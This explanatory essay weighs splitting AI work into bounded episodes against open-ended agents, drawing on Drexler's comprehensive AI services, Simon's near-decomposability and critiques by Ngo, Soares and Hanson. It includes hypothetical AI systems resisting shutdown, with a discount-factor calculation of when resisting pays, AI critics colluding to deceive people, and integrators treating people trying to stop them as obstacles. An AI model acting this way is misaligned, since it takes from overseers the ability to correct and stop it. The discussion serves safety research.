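# Splitting ongoing work into episodes: what happens to context, coherence and tradeoffs between tasks

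## What it means to split ongoing work into episodes

Splitting ongoing work into episodes means dividing a long-running objective into separate jobs, each with its own end, instead of giving it to one worker who stays with it throughout. Hospitals do something like this when nurses change shifts, and companies do it when they hire contractors for one project at a time. Some researchers think people could get most of the benefit of very capable AI systems, at less risk, by giving them only jobs that end. Critics reply that the hard part of a large undertaking is often the work between the jobs, which somebody or something still has to do.

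The AI form of the proposal comes from the engineer Eric Drexler. His 2019 technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a future in which advanced AI arrives as a growing collection of services, without needing a single machine with its own aims.

### One program, one year, two ways to look after it

Suppose an online shop has a program that takes card payments, sends refunds and produces the monthly accounts. Someone has to maintain the program for a year. During that time, banks will change their message formats, customers will report faults, and in the spring the shop will start selling in euros.

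The shop could hand the program to one AI agent on the first of January and let it watch for trouble and decide for itself what to fix next. This would be close to an open-ended agent, which is a system that keeps pursuing a goal over an unlimited period and chooses its own next tasks. It isn't fully open-ended because the contract ends in December.

Or the shop could order 200 separate jobs, about four a week. One job might be to let customers receive refunds in euros, changing only the refund code, finishing within six hours and spending no more than $50 on computing. This is a bounded task, a job with a stated result and fixed limits on time, resources and scope, after which the worker stops. An episode is one run of a bounded task, from start to end. Nothing passes from one episode to the next unless somebody writes it down. If the euro job fails and the shop orders it again, the two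 runs are separate episodes of the same bounded task.

Drexler calls an AI system that works this way an AI service. The online forum LessWrong defines this as a system that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's standard example is translation. A better translator might need to know a good deal of history and chemistry, but its task ends when it has translated the sentence. In a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) said that many services are agents, such as a self-driving car, which has to plan and make decisions. The car still counts as a service because its goal is bounded.

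Drexler points out in a later essay that dividing the labor doesn't require dividing the competence, because one large model could fill every role. The shop could give all 200 jobs to copies of the same model that would have served as the lasting agent. Each copy would be just as capable at programming but would have no information about what happened to this program in February.

Such knowledge is context, meaning whatever a worker knows about a piece of work beyond its written instructions, such as reasons, failed attempts and constraints. A lasting agent can build up context, but today's language models can take only a certain amount of text into account at one time, called the context window, and a long project overflows it. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* borrows a comparison from the AI company Anthropic to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory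 of the shift before. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a workaround in which the system keeps a log of everything that happened, stored outside the window, so that a restarted agent can read it and carry on from the last event.

A "lasting" agent of the present kind is therefore already a chain of shorter sessions. The parts that last are the log, the goal and the standing permission to decide what to do next. The shop's two options may differ little technically, and much of the difference between them is in who chooses job 13.

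Whoever does that choosing affects the program's coherence, meaning how well its parts fit together and serve one purpose. The integrator is whoever or whatever assigns the subtasks, weighs them against one another and answers for the whole. A lasting agent is its own integrator, at least for the day-to-day work. With 200 jobs, the integrator might be the shop's head engineer, another AI system or a committee. There might also be no integrator, which is easy to overlook because every job still has someone doing it.

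### Three different losses

In January, during job 12, a worker discovers that one partner bank rejects any refund that arrives within a minute of the original payment. The worker adds a sixty-second wait without recording the reason in the code, the refunds go through, and the job ends. In September, the worker on job 140 is told to make refunds faster, finds a pause that seems to do nothing, and removes it. The tests pass because the test system doesn't reproduce that bank's rule, and a few days later refunds start to fail.

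This is a loss of context. One sentence beside the code would have prevented it, but the worker in January had to guess which of the many things learned that day would matter in September. Anthropic's engineers describe the same difficulty with AI agents that shorten their own records to save room, because it is hard to know which pieces of text later steps will need. Knowledge of failed attempts is even easier to lose, since they usually leave no trace in the finished program.

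A cross-task tradeoff means accepting a worse result on one subtask because it makes the whole better. Suppose the shop's server has 8 gigabytes of memory to spare. One worker is improving the fraud check and would use 6 gigabytes to keep recent transactions in memory. Another is speeding up the monthly accounts and would use 5. Better notes would not help, because even if each worker knows what the other is doing, each has been told to do one thing well and has no reason to give way. Anyone looking at the whole program would notice that the accounts run overnight, when nobody is waiting for them, and would let them take ten minutes longer. Making this tradeoff requires a comparison of the two jobs, and then either the authority to decide between them or a charge for memory that leads the accounts worker to request less.

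Suppose three workers, each on a separate job, have to store dates. One writes the month first, another writes the day first, and the third counts the seconds since the start of 1970. All three pieces of code work. But at the end of the year the shop wants a single statement for each customer, and a payment marked 03/04 could be from March or April. The shop's manager can't fault any of the workers, because each did what the shop asked and no instruction mentioned dates. The jobs weren't competing for a scarce resource, and agreeing on a format would have sacrificed almost nothing, since any of the three would have worked if everyone had used it. But nobody was responsible for keeping the program coherent, which included noticing that it needed a rule for dates.

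Real cases combine these losses. If the three date jobs had run one after another, a good note from the first might have settled the format for the other two, and the missing owner would have done no harm. The losses are still worth distinguishing because fixing one can leave another unchanged.

### Splitting over time and splitting by subject

The same 200 jobs split the work in two ways. Jobs 12 and 140 are successive episodes, eight months apart, while the fraud check and the accounts are parallel subtasks under way in the same week.

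When work is split across time, information can travel only forward. The worker in September can read what the worker in January left behind but cannot ask them about it. The later worker therefore depends on the handoff, the transfer of unfinished work and its context from one worker or episode to the next. The natural remedies are records such as notes, logs, and tests that fail when someone removes a necessary wait.

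When work is divided by subject, the two workers could in principle talk, but each has to make choices before the other has finished, and each has a separate result to deliver. The remedies are rules agreed in advance about how the parts connect, a budget for whatever they share, and a person or mechanism to settle conflicts. Even an excellent handoff note wouldn't resolve the dispute over memory. Settling conflicts also doesn't supply missing context, so an excellent referee who arrives in September still wouldn't know why the refund code waits for sixty seconds.

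AI developers already divide work both by role and into sessions. Anthropic describes a system for building applications over several hours in which a planner, a generator and an evaluator have separate roles, and structured documents carry context from one session to the next. If such a system produces an incoherent program, either division could be at fault, and adding more documents would fix only some of the possible causes.

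### Why anyone would split the work

Some of the reasons for splitting work into episodes are ordinary. Short jobs are easier to price and check, and easier to reassign when a worker fails. The reason specific to AI concerns what a very capable system might do while pursuing a goal.

An agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, because being switched off would end its progress and having more money and computers would speed it up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence. Drexler accepts the argument but stresses that it depends on the agent's final goals concerning the future. A worker whose goal is only to complete the euro refunds within six hours and for $50 gains nothing by owning a data center next March. Plotting to get one would waste the time and money allotted to the refunds, so Drexler expects that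 developers who select for fast and cheap results would tend to weed out such behavior. His more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* also says that "completing an assignment on time and budget isn't an open-ended objective".

A fixed end date can remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown. Researchers often represent far-sightedness by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its full value. Suppose resisting shutdown means giving up a reward of c now and gaining a reward of r at every later step. If the work has no end in sight, those later rewards are worth r(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = rγ/(1 − γ), which is more than c whenever γ is greater than c/(c + r). With c = 9 and r = 1, any agent with γ above 0.9 has a reason to resist. If the work instead ends after k more steps, the sum has only k terms and cannot exceed kr, so with nine steps or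 fewer left, the agent never gains by resisting, however far-sighted it is.

This toy version leaves out nearly everything about real systems, but *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds the same kind of threshold in a fuller model. In that model, a misaligned agent gains from confronting the people who control it if and only if its discount factor is above a critical value.

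The sum stays above zero until the job is over, so a worker with five hours left still has some reason to keep running. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) repeats a well-known remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead", which makes the same point about a very bounded errand. A narrow subject is not enough protection by itself either. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky observing, around 1990, that a machine told to play the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. "Make refunds as reliable as possible" is also a narrow instruction with no natural end, so the task itself has to include limits on time and resources.

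It is also doubtful how dangerous a lasting agent is to begin with. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that agents in certain mathematical models tend to avoid shutdown because it closes off their options. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that they only conjectured, without extended argument, that such agents would also amass resources at everyone else's expense.

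Developers can also limit an agent without splitting its work into episodes. In a comment under *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler's essay on dividing planning and action among many systems, one reader asked why people couldn't just put time and budget constraints on a single agent. Nothing seems to prevent this, but a year-long limit would still give the agent a long time in which to choose its own tasks. Another option is to change the agent's preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to be neutral about how long they run. In simple simulated grid worlds, the agents came close to the best possible scores on both neutrality and usefulness.

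Bounded tasks weaken a motive without removing it, and there are alternatives to them, so it matters a great deal how much is lost by splitting the work. Even a modest gain in safety is worth losing a few comments in the code and an hour of the head engineer's week. But if splitting the work leaves the shop without a working program, a long-running agent with a strict budget starts to look better.

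### Where the disagreement lies

Drexler thinks the losses are modest and recoverable, because records, shared designs and people choosing among well-prepared options can restore most of what matters. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, argues that combining the pieces is itself the difficult work, and that a system able to do it well would probably need the long horizon and broad understanding of an open-ended agent. A third view is that prices can do much of the coordinating without an integrator, so charging the accounts job for each gigabyte would lead it to use less.

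They part on questions that evidence can at least partly settle:

- Can workers write context down, or does much of what job 12 learned resist being put into a note that job 140 would find and understand?
- How strongly do subtasks interact? A program with one quarrel over memory a year is a different problem from one with a quarrel in every job.
- Does coherence need one mind that holds the whole design, or will a page of agreed rules do?
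- Can people supply the integration, given 200 jobs a year, or 200 an hour?
- Who answers for the result when every job met its instructions and the customer's statement is still wrong?
- If the integrator is an AI system, must it be an open-ended agent? Should the answer be yes, the shop has taken the risk out of the 200 jobs only to put it back in the system that assigns them.

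## The case that the loss is modest and recoverable

Drexler bases the case on the observation that most of what a worker needs to know to do one job well is of little use in neighboring jobs. Knowledge comes in clusters, and a sensible division of labor follows the gaps between them. For example, a company that runs a chemical plant needs people who know organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, but merging their daily work would benefit hardly anyone.

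Somebody still has to run the plant as a whole. That person must know when the reactor will be ready, what it will cost and how much pressure the pipes have to withstand, but doesn't need to know most of the chemistry behind the pressure. Drexler calls this work cross-task management and argues that it has "only limited overlap" with the knowledge inside the tasks. If so, the online shop's integrator needs to know what the rest of the program can expect from the refund code, such as how fast it pays and in which currencies, but not how the code works. Splitting the work then puts at risk only the small amount of information that has to pass between tasks.

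Drexler's evidence comes mostly from human organizations, but he also cites one result from machine learning. In a 2017 translation system, a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. Nobody assigned the networks specialties, but during training each came to handle particular aspects of grammar or meaning. So dividing the labor can help even in a task that looks indivisible. The result is weaker evidence that separate workers can work well with little contact, because the managing component and the small networks learned together as one system.

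### The integration has to happen somewhere

Drexler argues that a single lasting agent would still need the same cross-task management, though it would be hidden, and uses the design of engineered products to explain why.

Suppose a customer wants a new machine. One AI service talks with the customer, using words, sketches and earlier designs, until it has an informal description. Another turns the description into technical specifications. The core of the system then proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints, including those that nobody stated because everyone takes them for granted. It stores new designs in a shared, indexed library, in a general form that later projects can build on. Experience with the finished products informs the next round of design.

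Human engineers organize their work in much the same way. An all-purpose agent that had taught itself engineering would also have to find out what the customer wants, propose designs, test them and remember what worked. "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away," Drexler writes. Coordination is also a requirement, and Drexler treats it as another service that AI systems can provide.

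The shared library is the main answer to the loss of context. A worker in September would start from what the library holds, including the refund design from January. Drexler describes the designs that the system keeps but doesn't mention the rejected ones. This is a gap, because failed attempts are easy to lose. But the system has already scored every candidate, so it could store the failures and their scores with little extra work.

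The dispute over the shop's 8 gigabytes of memory would be handled similarly. Someone could order a separate job to compare several ways of sharing the memory and recommend one by Friday. That job is also a bounded task because it has a stated result and a deadline.

Drexler's argument shows that splitting the work doesn't create the need for integration, but not that integration takes the same effort either way. An agent that wrote both the fraud check and the accounts already has the facts about both when they conflict, while separate workers have to ask one another and sometimes misunderstand the answers. How much extra effort this takes overall depends on how often such conflicts occur.

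Biomedical research is a harder case because it is broad. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, used "cure cancer" as an example of a goal that would be dangerous to give a superintelligent system. Drexler doubts that any developer would treat it as a single task. Even one new diagnostic test draws on several kinds of expertise, and other people choose which projects to fund, review the results, treat the patients and regulate the products. Some of these people already make tradeoffs between tasks as part of their jobs, as when a funding panel gives less to one promising drug so that the trial of another can finish.

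Having people check the subtasks takes time, though. In a 2019 blog post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes the writer Peter McCluskey, who guesses that the checking would delay cancer cures "maybe by hours, maybe by months" compared with a single agent. A delay of hours would be a modest loss, but a delay of months would be a large one because cancer kills close to ten million people a year.

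### Open agencies

Drexler later called this arrangement an open agency, in contrast to a unitary agent, which makes its own plans and carries them out. Someone gives several AI models a goal, and each proposes plans. Other models criticize and compare the plans, and most are discarded. People choose among the rest. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while independent monitors watch the results and report what needs revising.

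Drexler recommends the open agency for jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, which need many skills over a long time. A single agent may be the efficient choice for tasks like playing a board game or driving a car, where decisions follow one another quickly.

In the shop, a critic comparing the plans for the three jobs that store dates could notice the clashing formats before anyone wrote code. If the critic missed the clash, a monitor might find it in the first month's statements, and the planners could then add a job to settle on one format. Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes plans that "include plans for revising plans". Such revision could make the losses recoverable, because people can redraw a bad boundary between jobs once they notice it.

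The workers in these roles don't have to be narrow, because the same large model could fill all of them. Drexler's 2019 report gave some readers the impression that developers would instead train a new model from scratch for every task. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* describes this impression and says the report neglected foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses.

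Foundation models strengthen the case for splitting because a worker with broad knowledge needs a shorter briefing and can sometimes guess what it left out. The worker on job 140 might know that banks often have odd rules about refunds, and so look into an unexplained sixty-second wait before removing it. Splitting may also improve reliability, since *Role architectures applying LLMs to consequential tasks*, another of Drexler's essays, presents episodic tasks as a way to keep language models focused and predictable.

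Drexler still expects many workers to be specialists because of cost. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) explains that the computing needed to train a model grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger model also needs more training text. The budget for one model with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) could instead pay for 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The 10,000 small models would have 100 times as many parameters in total as the large one.

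But it is hard to have both advantages at once. Small models are cheap to run partly because each lacks the breadth that lets a large model work from a short briefing. Drexler proposes having large general models specialize in understanding the situation, keeping track of the context and directing the small ones. In that role, knowing what to ask would matter more than knowing the answers.

Drexler admits that coordination overhead, including the work of carrying context across boundaries, has so far undercut specialization. He argues that this overhead is now falling because AI systems can do the coordinating. One example is Biomni, a Stanford research system in which a language model directs 150 specialized biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. But the language model can keep all the context itself while the tools and databases answer its requests, so Biomni is weak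 evidence about dividing that context among many workers. The evidence for the wider trend is an AI-written summary that Drexler didn't check and asks readers not to cite as fact.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives a more famous example, the spacecraft that have reached the Moon. Human institutions divide such work among planning teams, decision-makers, units with fixed budgets and people who watch for problems. Drexler observes that no single person in such an institution understands everything and no unified agent controls the whole. Their success shows that work can be coherent without one mind holding the entire design.

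The Moon landings are better evidence for dividing work by subject than for dividing it over time. Many of the engineers stayed with the program for years and could ask a colleague why a valve was where it was. An institution that worked in episodes would have to find that answer in its records.

Drexler wrote in *The Open Agency Model* that merging all the roles into one opaque process would have serious drawbacks and that any gain in simplicity would be illusory. One commenter thought a closer look might reverse this conclusion, and added that a system can drift toward bad outcomes even if every component is sound, as companies full of decent people sometimes do.

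Another commenter doubted that choosing among proposals contributes much. Even if people could read four billion proposals, picking one would convey only about 32 bits about what they want, since 2³² is about 4.3 billion. A serious proposal contains thousands of bits, so almost all of its content would have to come from somewhere else. The commenter suggested giving feedback over many rounds instead. An open agency allows this, because people can revise the goal and the plan as they go, but then much of the value would come from revision and relatively little from choosing among plans.

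### Watchmakers and thin walls

The theory behind this view is much older than language models. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon asked why so many complex things, from living cells to companies, consist of parts that are themselves made of smaller parts. Drexler cites the paper for the general analysis.

Simon imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep phoning, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora has designed his watches so that ten parts make a stable subassembly, ten of these make a larger one, and ten of the larger ones make a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the unfinished assembly in his hands.

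Suppose a watchmaker has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without an interruption, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs to add only ten in a row without one, which has a probability of 0.99^10, or about 0.90, but he has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself).

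Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long, but the exact figure is about half that. If each step has probability p of being interrupted, a run of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − p)^n. It therefore takes 1/(1 − p)^n attempts on average, and an average attempt lasts (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p steps. The expected total is the product, ((1 − p)^−n − 1)/p steps. Simon's figure is higher because he counted only five steps for each of Hora's attempts, although most of them succeed and take all ten.

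| Chance of interruption at each step | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 2,316,000 | about 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,720 | about 1,116 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 |

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one interruption in 1,000 steps, Tempus is only about 50 percent slower. With fewer than about one in 4,800, Tempus is faster, because Hora has 110 extra steps to do. Similarly, a worker whose sessions keep ending or whose context window keeps overflowing gains a great deal from dividing a project into pieces that stay finished. A worker that could keep the whole project in mind for a year would gain much less, and the extra assembly might be a nuisance.

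Simon also gives Hora a watch that divides neatly into stable subassemblies. The shop's refund code looked like a stable subassembly in January, but it broke in September when another worker removed the wait.

Simon's example of a safe shows how much work it can save to check each part separately. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar would have to try about half of the 100^10 combinations, or 50 billion billion. If each dial clicks at the right setting, the burglar needs only about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. Drexler's cycle of proposing and testing designs benefits in the same way when workers can test each part by itself. But the tests have to be reliable, and the shop's tests wrongly indicated success when they passed without the sixty-second wait.

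Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the links between its parts are weak but not negligible. He describes a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions between cubicles in each room let a lot through. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later, the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days, it is almost the same throughout the building.

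In mathematical terms, let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j for each degree of difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large values of r_ij form square blocks along the diagonal of the table, one for each room. Everything outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. Simon draws two conclusions about systems like this:

- In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of what the other parts are doing.
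- In the long run, each part depends on the others only in an aggregate way.

After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is therefore enough to track temperatures throughout the building. Similarly, an integrator might need only a short report from each job on how much memory it uses, when it will finish and what it has to deliver to the other jobs. If the work is nearly decomposable, the integrator can ignore the other details of each job, so cross-task management would overlap little with the tasks themselves.

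Simon also proposes the "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. The shop's 200 jobs form 19,900 pairs. If each job affects only three others, 300 of those pairs matter, and a head engineer could keep a list of them. If each job affected half of the others, nearly 10,000 pairs would matter, too many for a list to be much help.

Simon concedes that hardly any of the systems one could imagine would be nearly decomposable. He argues that such systems are nevertheless common in nature, because systems built from stable parts are the ones that have had time to evolve. But he allows that we might simply fail to notice complex systems without this structure, because we would find them too hard to understand. In his own example of an economy, most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but household consumption has strong links to most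 of them. The monthly statement, which draws on every part of the shop's program, could be a similar exception.

### How large are the lumps?

Drexler leaves the degree of integration to convenience, so a developer can keep closely connected work together and split it where the connections are weak. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson asks how large the pieces have to be. A task is lumpy if breaking it up would make it much less efficient. If the natural lumps are small, separate services can compete with unified agents, but if they are very large, even a service confined to one lump could have enough scope to be dangerous.

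Hanson compares this to the size of companies. Most scholars today don't expect unregulated firms to become as large as the few giants Marx and Engels predicted, though many people found that prediction plausible. Economists study a related choice called "make or buy". A company tends to do better making something itself when the work needs close coordination with its central decisions, or when a useful contract is hard to write. Otherwise it often does better to buy. The shop could use the same test. It can order a currency converter from anyone, but it may want the same worker to handle refunds and payments, because each change to one affects the other.

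Several critics expect AI to come in larger units. The AI researcher Rohin Shah points out, in a passage that Hanson quotes, that deep learning has repeatedly done better when a system learns a whole task than when engineers divide it into stages. He therefore expects that once someone can build a single general agent, it will outperform separate services at most tasks. Richard Ngo likewise doubts that many complex tasks are easy to split up. Hanson answers that even the best learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much wider scope will need more.

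The history of companies supports Hanson's claim that lumps are much smaller than the whole economy, but it gives less support to six-hour jobs. A company can employ thousands of people for decades, and it exists partly because buying every small piece of work separately would be too much trouble. So the lumps might be small enough to prevent one agent from running everything and still be far larger than each of the shop's 200 jobs. The shop might have to order twenty larger jobs instead, each lasting a couple of weeks, which would make the limit on time correspondingly weaker.

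*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, says that Drexler writes to make readers aware of what people could build, which is not quite prediction or prescription. If so, Drexler only has to show that the losses can be modest when people divide the work well. Cotton-Barratt adds that Drexler says little about when people would want agents anyway.

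### What has to be true of the work

Two of the premises are empirical. The first is that interfaces are narrow, meaning that most jobs don't affect each other and a short statement covers what workers on other jobs need to know. An engineer could check this by counting how often a change to one part of a program forces changes elsewhere. The second is that workers can record what matters. To test this, someone could give a new worker only the notes from earlier jobs and compare the results with those of a worker who had done those jobs.

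Either premise can fail without the other. The bank's rule about refunds was about as narrow as an interface can be, yet nobody recorded it. Simon noticed that outlines tend to lose such details. An outline shows how the main parts relate and what each part contains, but it has no place for a link between a detail of one part and a detail of another. Notes that workers file job by job have the same gap. Conversely, in a program where every job affects every other, the workers could write down everything they knew, but the next worker would have to read all of it before changing a line.

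## The case that integration is where open-ended agency lies

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (January 2019), Richard Ngo used the essay itself as a counterexample to Drexler's report. He writes that he had to keep a whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time. He had formed it over months of reading and conversation, it kept changing as he wrote, and it drew on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how to divide the work of understanding a high-level idea among several services or, if one service did all the understanding, how it would work with another that did the writing.

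Ngo accepts much of Drexler's picture. He expects that AI services will be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that does nearly everything better than people. His doubts are mainly about the more powerful systems that come afterwards.

### Work that has to be kept whole

The essay example assumes that the parts of some tasks depend on one another so closely that short messages between them aren't enough. Ngo doubts that people can design the parts of a capable mind and the messages between them, because nobody understands the best ways to divide up thought. Drexler can't solve this by letting a system learn its own divisions, because each of his AI services has to perform a specific, known task. Ngo remarks that if any useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of the human brain would be one, and their combination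 would be as dangerous as any other agent.

Drexler asks what it would mean to train one undifferentiated system for everything. Conversation, driving and AI research have different inputs and different measures of success, and in 2019 researchers had trouble transferring skills even between similar games. He adds that a system trained for one job misses what it could have learned elsewhere. A driving system that has seen only roads may be unprepared for a child chasing a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. It would do better drawing on a separate model of human behavior trained in many settings.

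Later developments count against the first half of this reply. Large language models hold conversations, write programs and help with research, and they learned much of this from the single task of predicting text. The playground example could support either side, because a single system that had learned from both roads and playgrounds would also know about the child. Drexler also allows that separate components can be "deeply integrated" in how they represent information. The deeper the integration, the harder it is to tell what passes between them, which was Ngo's point.

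Drexler could more simply reply that one worker should write the whole essay in a week and then stop. The example shows that an essay about a difficult idea is a large lump, in Hanson's sense, but a large lump can still be finished. The writer also needs context from outside that week, in the form of the impression built up over the previous months. Ngo tried to write that impression down. His essay opens with a summary of Drexler's view, and although he revised the summary after Drexler commented on drafts, he still warned readers that he had probably misrepresented parts of it. Another writer could have started from that summary, but would have inherited any mistakes in it.

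### One set of abilities for many jobs

People use largely the same mental abilities for most of what they do. Ngo argues that if many AI services need similar abilities, merging them would be more efficient, and a single system that learns new tasks as quickly as people do would be better still. He thinks that by then developers would have built the general agent people were originally worried about.

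Drexler's report gives a good example of such savings. Google trained one translation model on 12 language pairs with no more parameters than it had used for a single pair (278 million), and the merged model came reasonably close to the best single-pair models. But the merged model's task still ended with each sentence, and learning more languages did not give it any longer-term goals.

Ngo's argument from shared abilities to an open-ended agent needs the further premise that a system able to learn any task will also keep choosing tasks for itself. The shop can run all 200 of its jobs on one model even if this premise is false.

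However, a company that saves money by using one model for everything gives up some of the protection that comes from having different critics. Drexler relies on AI critics to expose bad advice, and he lists similarity among AI systems, such as shared histories and objectives, as one of the conditions that would make it easier for them to deceive people together. A forum comment titled *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected from reading Drexler's writing back in the day* points out that the copies of ChatGPT share memories and that every copy gets each upgrade. Its author expects that if such a model ever came to deceive its developers, all the copies would have basically the same values, whatever their prompts.

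### The overseer

Even if developers build a set of bounded services, someone or something still has to combine them, which Ngo expects to be difficult. An overseer, his word for a service that allocates the others, would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning. It would probably also need arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue it.

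The danger depends on Ngo's explicit assumption that some combination of the services performs well on most complex tasks. An overseer of a dozen weak services couldn't do much harm, but nobody would use this approach if the services were that weak.

Drexler answers that coordination also consists of bounded jobs, such as asking users what they want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring quality and upgrading the services. In the shop, a year of overseeing could be split into 52 weekly jobs, with only the records carried over from one to the next. Each job would start from those records and end with about four new orders.

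Ngo guessed that Drexler would say this. The disagreement would then be about how well a divided overseer could compete with a whole one, which depends on how well overseeing can be split up. It may be harder to split up than most tasks, since much of the work is noticing how other jobs affect each other. In week 30, the overseer might need to know that memory was moved from the accounts to the fraud check in week 9, and a one-line record would be enough for that. It is harder to record a growing suspicion that the refund code is fragile and will need rewriting before the shop adds another currency.

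Long episodes matter more for safety than anything else on Ngo's list, because an overseer with a year left to run has much more to gain from avoiding shutdown than one that will finish this week.

### Is there a workable size?

Ngo sums up his objections as a dilemma. The more powerful each service is, the harder it is to ensure its safety, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

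Both trends can hold and still leave a workable range of power. Let p_min be the least power at which the combined services can compete, and p_max the greatest power at which each service is still safe. Drexler's approach works if p_min ≤ p_max. Ngo's dilemma is a reason to expect the range to be narrow, but it doesn't imply that it is empty.

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares argues with imaginary versions of other researchers, and he apologizes in advance for any misrepresentation. He tells "Imaginary Eric" that splitting AI into services will either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", which would make the services irrelevant, or produce one service with enough general intelligence to contain the whole alignment problem, that of getting a very capable system to pursue what people intend.

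Soares's reasoning relies on an expectation he calls the sharp left turn. At some point, he thinks, a system's abilities will begin to carry over to many new kinds of problems, while the good behavior its developers trained into it will not. If useful ability arrives only with such a jump, a service would be too weak before the jump and unsafe after it, so p_min would be greater than p_max. Soares also expects that somebody's undivided system would make the jump before a group of people with limited services could prevent a disaster. He is describing his thinking rather than attempting a full argument, and he doesn't define the heart of intelligence or show that it can't be spread over several systems.

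Drexler would allow powerful services but have many different critics check them, each with only the information relevant to its task. He argues that it is difficult for systems to collude in deceiving people when many are involved, they know different things, and any one of them can spoil the plan. This is a strong argument when several services can judge the same question. It works less well when only the overseer can see all the work, because a critic that has seen only the refund code can't tell whether postponing the fraud check was wise. The critics would need much more context to judge that.

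### Steering around obstacles

In a later post, Soares gives a reason to think that systems able to carry out long projects also tend to be agents. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023) says that a system wants an outcome if it keeps bringing that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition makes no claim about feelings. Soares borrows an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

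Long projects run into obstacles that no plan could list in advance. To finish such a project reliably, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way around it and return to the same goal. A system that switched goals at every obstacle would seldom finish. Soares therefore regards succeeding at long tasks and wanting things as more or less the same fact.

The post doesn't discuss integrators, but it applies to them directly. Suppose a bank postpones its new message format just before the shop starts selling in euros, and the currency converter rounds incorrectly. A worker on a six-hour job can report either problem and stop, but the integrator, who has to get the shop selling in euros, must find a way around both. Splitting the work would then leave most of the wanting, in Soares's sense, with the integrator.

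Soares also claims that a system may steer toward a target other than the one its developers trained it on, though he admits he gives even less argument for this. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting good meals and the admiration of friends, and later invented birth control. A system with the wrong target that had become very good at removing obstacles might treat people trying to shut it down as an obstacle too.

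There is some evidence that adaptability and performance go together. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes simple tests meant to measure qualities such as persistence and adaptability in AI agents. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems for agents to fix. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. Soares would expect this result, but it would also follow if capable models do well on most tests. Each SWE-bench problem is also a bounded task, so an agent can be very good at getting around obstacles until the fault is fixed without having any goal that lasts beyond the task.

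Several readers of Soares's post objected that the target may come from the question. A system that gives good advice on how to start selling in euros could give equally good advice on selling in yen, so people could redirect it by changing the prompt. One reader asked why people couldn't ask again for the best next step after each surprise, so that the model wouldn't have to keep a target from one day to the next. A possible answer is that the model and the program that repeatedly prompts it, taken together, still keep steering toward selling in euros. The objection and this answer can both be right, because the objection is about the model alone.

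A critical review posted under the same article describes three ways Soares could be right about long tasks without disaster following. A system could want a distant result but want even more to act with integrity. Its developers could shape the want for that result so that betraying people never becomes attractive in new situations. Or people could decide not to build systems that pursue distant goals on their own, and keep a person in the loop.

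### Choosing what to look at

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that keeping a person in the loop is a disadvantage, so competition will favor systems that act on their own over tool AIs, which only give people information. A navigation app is a tool AI because it calculates the route and a person drives.

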